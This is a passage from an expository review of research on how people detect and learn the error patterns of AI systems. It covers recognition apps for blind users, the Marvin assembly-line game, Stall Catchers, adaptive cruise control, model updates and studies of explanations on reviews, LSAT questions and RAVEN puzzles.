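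Das and colleagues also separated failures inside the robot, such as a fault in its motor control, from failures caused by its surroundings, such as a hidden object. The second kind is closer to a dark room or a covered label. For these failures, explanations significantly improved how well people identified the problem, but the improvement in remedies was not significant (p = 0.083), possibly because participants could see the scene for themselves. Explanations might help more when someone cannot see what is blocking the camera, but the experiment did not test this.

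In a second study with 41 people, a neural network trained on kitchen scenes wrote explanations for failures in an office. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones the researchers had written, but each group had only 12 to 15 people, too few to show that the two kinds are equally good. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that performed best on the office scenes, which probably made the explanations look more reliable than they would be in a new place.

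Across those versions, the network gave exactly the right explanation about 82 per cent of the time. It had trouble distinguishing between an object that was too far away and one that was too close to other objects. Someone who trusted the wrong explanation might push the robot closer when they needed to clear space around the object. These experiments measured whether people could name a remedy, but not whether they could carry it out.

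### "Don't know" without a reason

Blind users of a recognition app have to correct a bad photo themselves, often without being able to see what is wrong with it. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) gave 12 blind and low-vision people an app that could identify 15 products, including Coca-Cola, Diet Coke and two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water. The participants used the app at home, twice on each product.

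The app replied "Don't know" if its confidence in the best label was below 0.4 or if its entropy was above 2.0. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible labels:

H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i), where the sum runs over all labels i.

It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Neither number identifies a flaw in the picture, so the app could not tell participants whether the product was too far away, badly lit or facing the wrong way.

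Participants had to keep taking photographs until the app gave a label. The app returned "Don't know" 216 times, and the researchers recorded what participants did next.

| What participants did next | Cases |
|---|---|
| Turned the object to show another side | 119 |
| Moved the camera to show another side | 29 |
| Moved the object to another place | 23 |
| Held the object differently | 17 |
| Changed the distance | 11 |
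| Changed nothing | 10 |
| Something else | 7 |

In all but ten cases, participants changed something that could plausibly help, such as turning an object whose label might be on the other side, although none had expertise in machine learning. The researchers also looked for changes in lighting but list none among the participants' strategies. The rooms may have been bright enough, or participants may have had no reason to suspect the light. An app that could detect darkness would be most useful in the second case.

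Only 76 per cent of the labels that passed the app's confidence check were correct. On average, participants noticed 49 per cent of the wrong labels and accepted the rest, so over-reliance was about 51 per cent and the recovery rate was at most 49 per cent.

Participants found mistakes by touch or by comparing products. One could tell a tin of diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth felt more liquid. Another noticed an error only when the app gave two LaCroix cans the same flavour. Touch cannot distinguish Coca-Cola from Diet Coke, because the cans have the same shape and weight. When participants accepted a wrong label, they were certain or very certain of their judgement 84 per cent of the time.

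Trying the task again did not help participants find more errors. They detected 51 per cent of the errors on the first attempt and 46 per cent on the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had only 12 participants, and their scores varied widely, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction. On the second attempt, participants took 4.2 seconds over each judgement instead of 6.8, but were less certain. One participant lost confidence because the app gave different answers for the same product, and repeating the task did not reveal which answer was wrong or what to change.

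### Guidance before the photograph

An app can also help users aim the camera before they take a picture. Nine of Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants said in interviews that framing was difficult, and one did not know how far from an object to hold the phone. Some already used apps that help with framing. Voice Dream Scanner plays a tone that gets louder and steadier as the camera position improves, and Seeing AI announces whether a face is at the bottom left, the top right or the centre of the picture.

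A continuous tone lets the user correct the position in small steps and hear the effect of each one. After a rejection, the user knows the flaw but has to guess how far to move and take another photograph to check. With a tone, the user can follow the sound to a better position without needing an explanation. But if the tone tracks only framing, the user can't tell from it that the picture is too dark.

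In *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), 26 blind people described how they check the output of such apps. They wanted better camera guidance but disagreed about confidence ratings. Some thought ratings would save time by letting them quickly discard doubtful results, while others expected them to interrupt what they were doing. Camera guidance has the advantage of helping a person correct the input.

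Neither study compared people with and without guidance, so they show that people want guidance but not how much it improves the pictures. The advantage of an instruction also depends on whether the system can identify the remedy. Das and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots successfully asked people for specific help. When the system can detect a problem but not its solution, naming the cause lets people use their own knowledge of the room or the object.

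### When another attempt will not help

Some users understand the problem but cannot fix it. A nurse may have no room that can be darkened, and a person in a power cut may have no lamp. A technician can reattach a loose electrode but cannot stop a patient's tremor, and a sonographer who adjusts the probe may still be limited by the patient's body. In these cases, even an accurate explanation won't lead to better input, and asking the user to try again wastes time or adds risk.

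Repeated failure is itself a sign that the user may be in this position. Suppose that 10 per cent of people whose first photograph is rejected have a problem they cannot fix, and that each retake succeeds 60 per cent of the time for everyone else. After three failed retakes, the share of the remaining people who cannot fix the problem is:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40³) = 0.63, or 63 per cent.

After repeated failed attempts, the app should probably stop asking for photographs. The best limit depends on how much each attempt burdens the patient, so it should be lower for a scan that keeps a patient on dobutamine than for a picture of a rash. TrueImage stopped after four attempts. If all four photographs are inadequate, a doctor who receives the best one needs to know that it failed the check.

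Other errors persist because the system is at fault. Alharbi and colleagues found that apps for blind people had trouble with complex page layouts, some languages and objects from some cultures. They cite an estimate that commercial text-recognition software is less than 75 per cent accurate on printed Arabic. An earlier estimate for printed English was 99 per cent. Someone who straightens a letter printed in Arabic and photographs it in good light may still get garbled text.

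The blind people in that study had other ways to check an answer. They used touch and other non-visual skills, compared apps and devices, and sometimes asked a sighted person. They also tested apps on familiar things when a mistake would do little harm.

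## Whether users learn from experience when the system fails

Some of the blind people whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed tried apps on familiar objects to find out when they could trust them. They were learning the app's error boundary. For someone whose captioning app often misnames tins in blurred photographs, this takes four steps:

1. See the outcome. The user opens the tin and finds that the caption was wrong.
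2. Notice the shared condition. After several such surprises, the user realises that the photographs were blurred.
3. Recall it. The next time a photograph is blurred, the user remembers the earlier mistakes.
4. Act on it. The user retakes the photograph or checks the tin some other way.

Learning can fail at any of these steps. The blind users in Hong and Kacorri's study may not have got past the first step, because repeating the task did not show them which labels were wrong. A user who cannot see the blur may not get past the second step.

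### When partial learning makes things worse

Suppose that an AI system is right about 95 per cent of clear pictures and 60 per cent of blurred ones. The person using it would be right about 80 and 75 per cent without help, and one picture in five is blurred. The figures are invented, but they show what learning can gain:

- always following the AI: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88%
- following it on clear pictures only: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 91%

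Now suppose the user has learned only part of the pattern, and overrules the AI on half of the blurred pictures but also on a fifth of the clear ones. Their accuracy is:

0.8 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 87.1%

This user distrusts the AI in roughly the right place and still does worse than someone who never adapted. Overruling it costs 15 points of accuracy on a clear picture and gains 15 on a blurred one, but clear pictures are four times as common. If b is the share of blurred pictures on which the user overrules the AI and c the share of clear ones, the change in accuracy compared with always following is:

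0.03b − 0.12c

Distrust therefore helps only if the user overrules the AI more than four times as often on blurred pictures as on clear ones. The formula assumes that the user cannot tell which answers are wrong within each kind of picture. A user who can spot an implausible caption would do better.

The user would also struggle to tell whether their strategy was working. Over 100 pictures, luck alone typically moves a score of 88 per cent up or down by about 3 points, as much as perfect switching would add.

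### Why some boundaries are easier to learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) treat the error boundary as a function from the input to whether the system is right, and the user's mental model of that boundary as a function from the input to whether the user trusts the system. The two functions may depend on different features, because the user may not see everything the system uses.

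To find out what makes the two functions match, the researchers built a game. Crowdworkers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin recommended whether each was defective. They could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when:

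4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p is above 80 per cent.

The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could score well only by learning when the AI system, Marvin, was wrong.

On average, workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. The paper describes one worker for whom Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. After learning to overrule it on those too, she made a mistake on another small red one. It was only after this mistake that she treated all small circles as unreliable, whatever their colour. Most of her mistakes came before round 45, so she needed dozens of rounds to learn the pattern, even though it had no exceptions and she saw the outcome of every choice.

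Workers scored higher when Marvin's error boundary was simpler, such as when it failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers then had more possible explanations for each error.

How consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule also mattered. In some versions, Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted the error rule, and in one it was also sometimes wrong about objects that didn't. The table adds the average pay for accepting, calculated from the payoffs.

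| Error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Average pay for accepting, fits the rule | Average pay for accepting, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time towards 100 per cent, though more slowly when the errors were less regular. In the last, it stayed close to 50 per cent. The best strategy was the same in all four, but workers who followed it in the last version still lost 16 cents on about one in seven of the recommendations they accepted, and such losses look like evidence that the strategy is wrong.

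The real boundary for blurred photographs looks more like this last version. In the test by Garg and colleagues, Molmo erred on 64 per cent of the flawed photographs and 13 per cent of the clear ones. GPT-4.1 erred on 25 per cent of the flawed photographs and 1.5 per cent of the clear ones, so a user who expected it to fail on every flawed photograph would be wrong three times out of four. Blur also varies by degree, whereas each shape in the game was either a circle or not.

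The game probably overstates how well people learn even simple boundaries. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed. Few later experiments seem to have compared different patterns of AI error, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes such research as scarce.

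### What feedback teaches

Marvin's errors followed a rule that the researchers had written. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) tested whether people could learn to predict a real model, which answered questions about photographs. Each of 280 crowdworkers saw 100 pictures with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?", and predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer. Some workers saw the result after each of the first 50 pictures. The last 50 served as the test, and nobody received feedback on them.

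| What workers predicted | Simple strategy | Without feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would be right | 58.3% (always predict "right") | 62.7% | about 75.8% |
| The model's exact answer | 31.4% (its usual answer to that question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Fifty examples were therefore enough to teach people something that carried over to new pictures. Part of what they learned was simple, for example that the model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". Workers also realised that it counted badly and relied on the general layout of the scene. These are mostly tendencies of the model rather than effects of poor pictures, and they are easier to spot when one question appears 100 times in a row than in ordinary use.

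Explanations made no significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without it, or only during the practice pictures. Some workers saw the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, and others saw one of two kinds of saliency map. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. The 280 workers were spread over two tasks and many arrangements, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

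*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports the opposite. Its participants also predicted whether a model would be right, and explanations improved their predictions when the model was wrong. The results may differ because this study used different explanations, including interactive ones. Improvement on wrong answers alone is weak evidence that people have learned where the model fails, because someone who simply becomes more suspicious will predict more of the failures but also mistake more right answers for wrong ones.

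People may get better at predicting a system's failures after working with it for longer. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, mentions a researcher who worked on such question-answering models and was right 80 per cent of the time when predicting, without feedback, whether the model would succeed or fail. A computer vision researcher from outside that speciality was right 60 per cent of the time. This comparison of two people is only anecdotal, but it fits the main result.

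Users get feedback much less consistently outside the laboratory. A user who eats the beans named in a caption learns that the caption was right, but one who throws away a lotion bottle may never find out that the caption named the wrong variety. What users learn also depends on what they already believe, and a false belief can last a long time if it keeps them from testing it. Users who trust an app don't check its answers, so they miss its errors. Others discard every answer about a blurred photograph and never discover how many were right.

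### Catching errors without learning the pattern

People can also correct a system without knowing its error boundary. In the online game Stall Catchers, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or stalled. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 58 of the game's players a simulated AI assistant that was right 75 per cent of the time.

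The players first judged videos alone. They then judged 40 with an assistant's recommendations, seeing the correct answer after each, and another 40 with recommendations but no answers. Half the videos in each set showed stalled vessels. Different players had different assistants. One made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel, another mostly missed stalls, and a third mostly raised false alarms.

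| Assistant | Errors on 20 stalled vessels | Errors on 20 flowing vessels | Players who identified the pattern | Wrong recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 12 of 19 | 56% |
| Misses stalls | 9 | 1 | 4 of 17 | 48% |
| Raises false alarms | 1 | 9 | 5 of 16 | 68% |

When asked at the end whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72 per cent of players disagreed or were unsure. When they had to choose, 62 per cent answered that it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel, which was the most common answer for all three assistants. The 12 players who were right about the balanced assistant may therefore have chosen that answer by default. The other two assistants made nine errors of one type for every error of the other, but only nine of the 33 players who had one of them and answered the question identified the more common type.

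This error boundary was about as simple as possible, and the players had seen the correct answer 40 times. But they were also busy judging the videos, whereas Marvin's users had nothing else to learn. The players had about ten errors from which to find the pattern, and nobody had asked them to look for one. Feedback shows users when the system is wrong, but finding the pattern in its errors takes attention that they may not have to spare while working.

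Even so, players overruled many wrong recommendations, most often those from the assistant that raised false alarms. Before they had any help, they had recognised 75 per cent of flowing vessels but only 57 per cent of stalled ones. When this assistant wrongly called a flowing vessel stalled, they could often see for themselves that blood was moving. They were relying on their own knowledge of blood vessels, which happened to be better for the kind of vessel this assistant misjudged.

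Players' skill made a large difference for the same reason. Those who had done best alone rejected 80 per cent of the assistant's wrong recommendations and about 9 per cent of its right ones, while the weakest rejected 36 per cent of the wrong ones and about 23 per cent of the right ones. Players overall improved from 66 to 73 per cent with the assistant, slightly below the 75 per cent they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

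The most common strategy, which 19 players described, was to follow the assistant when unsure. One player followed it when a video was "too grainy" to judge. The researchers had set the assistant's errors by type of vessel, not image quality, so this player had no particular reason to distrust it on grainy videos. But if a real system failed on noisy images, someone with the same habit would rely on it most where it is least reliable. That could still be sensible if the system handles the noise better than the person does.

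Players also rated the assistant higher when the feedback stopped. On a five-point scale, they rated its performance at 2.45 after the videos with correct answers and 3.32 after the videos without them, though it was right 75 per cent of the time in both. The videos without answers always came second, so familiarity may explain part of the rise. The rise is also consistent with people forgetting about errors they no longer see.

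### Errors on tasks that look easy

People usually start with some mental model of a machine, and they tend to expect it to have trouble with the things they find hard themselves. This expectation is wrong for some poor photographs, where a person can still read the label but the model cannot, as happened with the tin of beans.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to an AI tool's errors on simple and complex diagrams. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

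People bid less after seeing more failures, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates people had just watched, each use would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore moved sensibly, but fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. This benchmark is rough because participants now had to write the requests themselves and may have doubted their own skill, which could also explain why bids were so low after a single failure.

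Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs a separate test.

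Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a system depends on whether its pattern of errors matches what they expect and on how clearly they perceive that pattern. People rely on a calculator, which is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. If this is right, users could adapt to a captioning app that fails on photographs they can read easily, provided that the pattern is clear enough. The experiment's main results average bids over easy and hard diagrams, so they do not show whether people learned to bid less for the kind on which the tool had failed.

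### First impressions and limits that drivers never meet

Studies of driver assistance follow people over weeks or months, long enough to test whether they remember what they have learned. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the car in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Because of these sensor limits, its failures are closer to environmental errors than Marvin's or the diagram tool's failures are.

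In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) examined how drivers' initial information about adaptive cruise control affects their later beliefs about it. In the experiment, which is described in the doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, three groups of 17 people drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the system, another an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third a description that added problems which never occurred.

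With experience, the three groups' beliefs converged towards those of the correctly informed group, but their trust changed differently. It rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, who met the same failures as everyone else but had expected them. It also rose, from a lower start, among drivers whose description had contained too many warnings. Among drivers given the idealised description, trust fell with each drive and did not recover.

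To measure whether drivers anticipated trouble, the researchers recorded how often the drivers worked on a visual side task that was available throughout each drive. The correctly informed drivers worked on it less when approaching a situation the system might not handle. Those given the idealised description did so only on later drives, after the first failure had caught them unprepared. Drivers can therefore learn a system's limit from experience, but only after it fails, which on a real road could cause a crash.

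Drivers also forgot limits that they had read about but never encountered. In the simulator, the third group's belief in the extra problems faded, and by the second drive these drivers were less alert to them. The problems did not exist, so the drivers were right to forget them. In the second study in the thesis, published as *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, fifteen new users read the owner's manual and then drove a real car along the same route ten times in two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 kilometres and three and a half hours of driving. They tended to forget limits that the manual described but the route did not produce. This is more worrying, because a different road or worse weather could still have triggered those limits.

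A warning about blurred photographs could fade in the same way for someone whose kitchen is bright. Rare conditions are the hardest to learn and the easiest to forget. If a condition that causes errors comes up in one use out of a hundred, independently each time, the chance that a user has not met it after n uses is:

0.99ⁿ

After 100 uses, 37 per cent of users would never have met the condition, and another 37 per cent would have met it only once. A single failure is rarely enough to show what caused it. Nearly three-quarters of users would therefore have little chance of learning this part of the boundary from their own experience, even if they saw every outcome.

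Longer experience with a system does not necessarily improve users' understanding of it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research organisation, followed drivers for six months in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models of ADAS Technology*. Groups that started with little knowledge of their car's assistance systems did not improve, and some understood less at the end than at the start. The drivers' knowledge scores also did not predict how they handled unusual situations in a simulator, but the foundation thinks this is probably because the pandemic had reduced the number of participants.

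A smaller study, *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), did find a link between what drivers knew about the system and how they reacted when it failed. Among drivers who already used adaptive cruise control, the response depended on their mental model of the system and not on how much they trusted it. The study had only 26 participants, and some had never used the system, so the evidence on experienced users comes from very few people.

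Beggiato's thesis recommends occasionally reminding drivers of the system's limits, for example on the car's display. For a photograph, the app could warn the user when it detects blur, so the user would not have to remember anything.

### When an update moves the boundary

Even a user who has learned the boundary and remembers it can be caught out if the developer changes the model. Bansal and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment of theirs in which an update made the AI more accurate but introduced errors where the old version had been right. People went on trusting it there, and the update could leave the person and the AI together worse off. The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

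compatibility = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version gets right

Accuracy can rise while this score is low, because the new version may fix many old errors and add fewer new ones.

The invented example shows how the harm arises. Suppose that an update makes the AI right about 90 per cent of pictures, whether clear or blurred. Its overall accuracy rises from 88 to 90 per cent. A user who had learned the old boundary perfectly still follows the AI on clear pictures and overrules it on blurred ones, which now gives:

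0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 87%

Before the update, the same habit gave 91 per cent. The user loses 4 points because the AI now makes more errors on clear pictures, where they don't check its answers. They also gain nothing from its improvement on blurred pictures, because they still discard those answers. Someone who had learned nothing and followed every answer would have gained 2 points.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers penalise new errors during training, particularly on inputs where users have come to trust the system. This may reduce accuracy, but they argue that a small loss is often worthwhile if people can then work with the system better. Compatibility would not fully protect the user in the example, though. They habitually discard the AI's answers on blurred pictures, so they would not find out that it now handles them well and would miss out on the improvement.

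## Whether knowing how or when a system fails reduces mistakes

Few of the Stall Catchers players worked out what their assistant tended to get wrong, although they saw the correct answer 40 times. A developer who knows the pattern could simply tell users about it. This could help in two ways. Users might overrule more of the system's wrong answers, which raises the recovery rate, or accept more of its right ones, which lowers under-reliance. If the system is right in a share a of cases, the two combine as follows:

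accuracy with the system = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × recovery rate

When a system is right three times out of four, a one-point fall in under-reliance raises accuracy three times as much as a one-point rise in the recovery rate. An explanation that only makes people more trusting can therefore improve their results while making them worse at catching errors. That decline in catching errors would not show up in overall accuracy or ratings of trust.

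### A reason why the aid may err

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

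A general reason like this makes an error understandable, and perhaps less alarming, but does not identify the slides on which the aid is wrong. The restored trust reduces mistakes only if the aid is more accurate than the student, and the reason could sound equally convincing whether or not it is. Suppose a student working alone is right on 80 per cent of the slides. If the reason persuades the student to follow the aid again, the student's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points with an aid that is right on 90 per cent, but falls by 20 with one that is right on 60 per cent.

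The same could happen with a captioning app. A user who learns that blur caused a wrong caption may forgive the app and trust it as before. To avoid the next mistake, the user also needs to know when a photograph is blurred.

### How the system works

People who understand a system might be able to foresee its errors themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated what apartments in New York had sold for with help from a statistical model. The simplest version of the model used two features:

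predicted price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the predictions. Two more groups used a version of the model with eight features, again with or without the formula. All four groups saw the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

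To create an obvious mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms because it ignores the number of bedrooms, so the prediction is far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version without its formula, although following it would have improved their estimates. On the strange apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who did not. This effect was reliable but small, accounting for about 0.9 per cent of the variation in how far people departed from the model, based on the paper's test statistic.

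Three further experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first priced every apartment without the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | about 400 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
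| 4, with a warning | about 400 | A message called the apartment unusual | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two explanations for the first results. The numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the apartment itself. People who had just guessed the model's inflated price might also have anchored on their guess, meaning that they stayed close to it. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the difference remained, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation.

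The researchers warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. People who read the warning moved further from the inflated prediction, whether or not they could see the model's formula. Like a message from a quality gate, the warning was about the input, and people did not need to understand the model to use it. However, the researchers showed it only for the two apartments on which they expected the model to be badly wrong. A real detector would also raise false alarms, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

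The formula did help the researchers, who noticed the large sum it adds for each bathroom and designed the strange apartment around it. The participants had to notice the same weakness while estimating a price. Knowing how a model works can therefore help someone who has time to search for its weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

### Why the system gave this answer

An explanation of a single answer is more directly relevant to a user's decision than a general formula. Many studies have found that such explanations improve people's results, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent of the time with an AI that was right 87.0 per cent of the time. An explanation could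 improve people's accuracy with such an AI just by persuading them to agree with it more often.

In their own experiments, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions right. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for a review and a short written argument for an LSAT question.

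On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when highlights also explained the recommended answer. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on this task or the others. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a researcher instead of software did not significantly improve the results either.

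The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer on the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong about 7 of the 25 low-confidence reviews and 1 of the 25 high-confidence ones. People agreed with the AI less on the low-confidence reviews, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because the AI was still right about 18 of those 25 reviews, so someone who overruled it on all of them would correct 7 errors but introduce 18.

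An explanation can keep people close to a wrong answer even when they have evidence against it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs and an AI's score for each. For three applicants, the score was 40 per cent below their true suitability. When the score was too low, people who saw an explanation gave ratings closer to it than people who didn't. Explanations made little difference when the score was accurate. The explanations apparently made the low scores more convincing, although the researchers had expected them to make the mismatch between CV and score more surprising.

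*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested a visual explanation for TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts identify the hotel room in a photograph, for example from an advertisement linked to human trafficking. TraffickCam ranks similar pictures from a large collection, and the user decides which ones show the same hotel. The explanation is a heatmap that marks the areas that made the AI rate two pictures as similar. In one pair, it highlights the decorative strips of cloth across two beds, and a careful user can see that their stripes differ.

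The heatmaps affected neither accuracy nor confidence. This is weak evidence that they are useless, because only 45 people remained in the analysis and each searched for four hotels. The researchers also excluded seven people who had the heatmaps but never opened them. This left only people who chose to use the heatmaps in that group, so the groups were no longer strictly random.

### Written explanations on two kinds of puzzle

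*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the recovery rate directly. In the first study, 27 students solved RAVEN puzzles, in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden rule and one panel is missing. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

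Two larger studies, one using RAVEN puzzles and the other LSAT questions, gave each group of 20 students a different kind of support. The AI was wrong on four of the ten problems in each study, so each group faced 80 wrong answers in total. The table leaves out two of the RAVEN groups with AI support. The accuracy in the first row comes from the formula at the start of the section.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
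|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | Explanation written by the AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| RAVEN | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the RAVEN puzzles, students with written explanations corrected about 13 of the 80 wrong answers, and students with probabilities corrected 30. The difference across all the kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The first group also got its answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the second got its answers and probabilities from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. The second group may have corrected more answers because DCNet's errors were easier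 to spot.

The LSAT results suggest the opposite. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers for every group, and students who read its explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60 per cent. The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a copying error, but separate comparisons support the advantage in accuracy.

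Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal account suits a verbal problem, whereas a student has to translate a verbal account of a RAVEN puzzle back into shapes. The probabilities also differed. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

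The choice of task can't be the whole explanation either, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no benefit from written arguments. The newer study took its expert explanations from that earlier one. For wrong options, one of Bansal's team had written supporting arguments in the style of the textbook's explanations of the right ones. An AI's own argument for a wrong answer might contain a gap that a reader can find. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why students caught more errors with the AI's explanations than with the experts'.

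### Explanations that are themselves wrong

Explanations can also be wrong themselves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises three experiments that used deliberately incorrect explanations. In a study by Morrison and colleagues, such explanations made people worse at identifying birds, particularly those who knew little about birds. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect explanations of architectural styles also harmed people's performance afterwards, when they worked without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues reported a similar pattern with logic puzzles.

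Real explanations are more often partly wrong, so Baer and colleagues tested degrees of error. They invented a simple AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes based on one stretch of each line. A heatmap marked the stretch the AI supposedly used, which overlapped the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant. The 200 participants practised predicting the AI's answers on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted its answers on 20 more without feedback. The rule was artificial, so common sense and expertise could not help them.

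People predicted the AI's answers less well at 70 per cent overlap than at 100. Lowering the overlap to 55 per cent made no further difference, and the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

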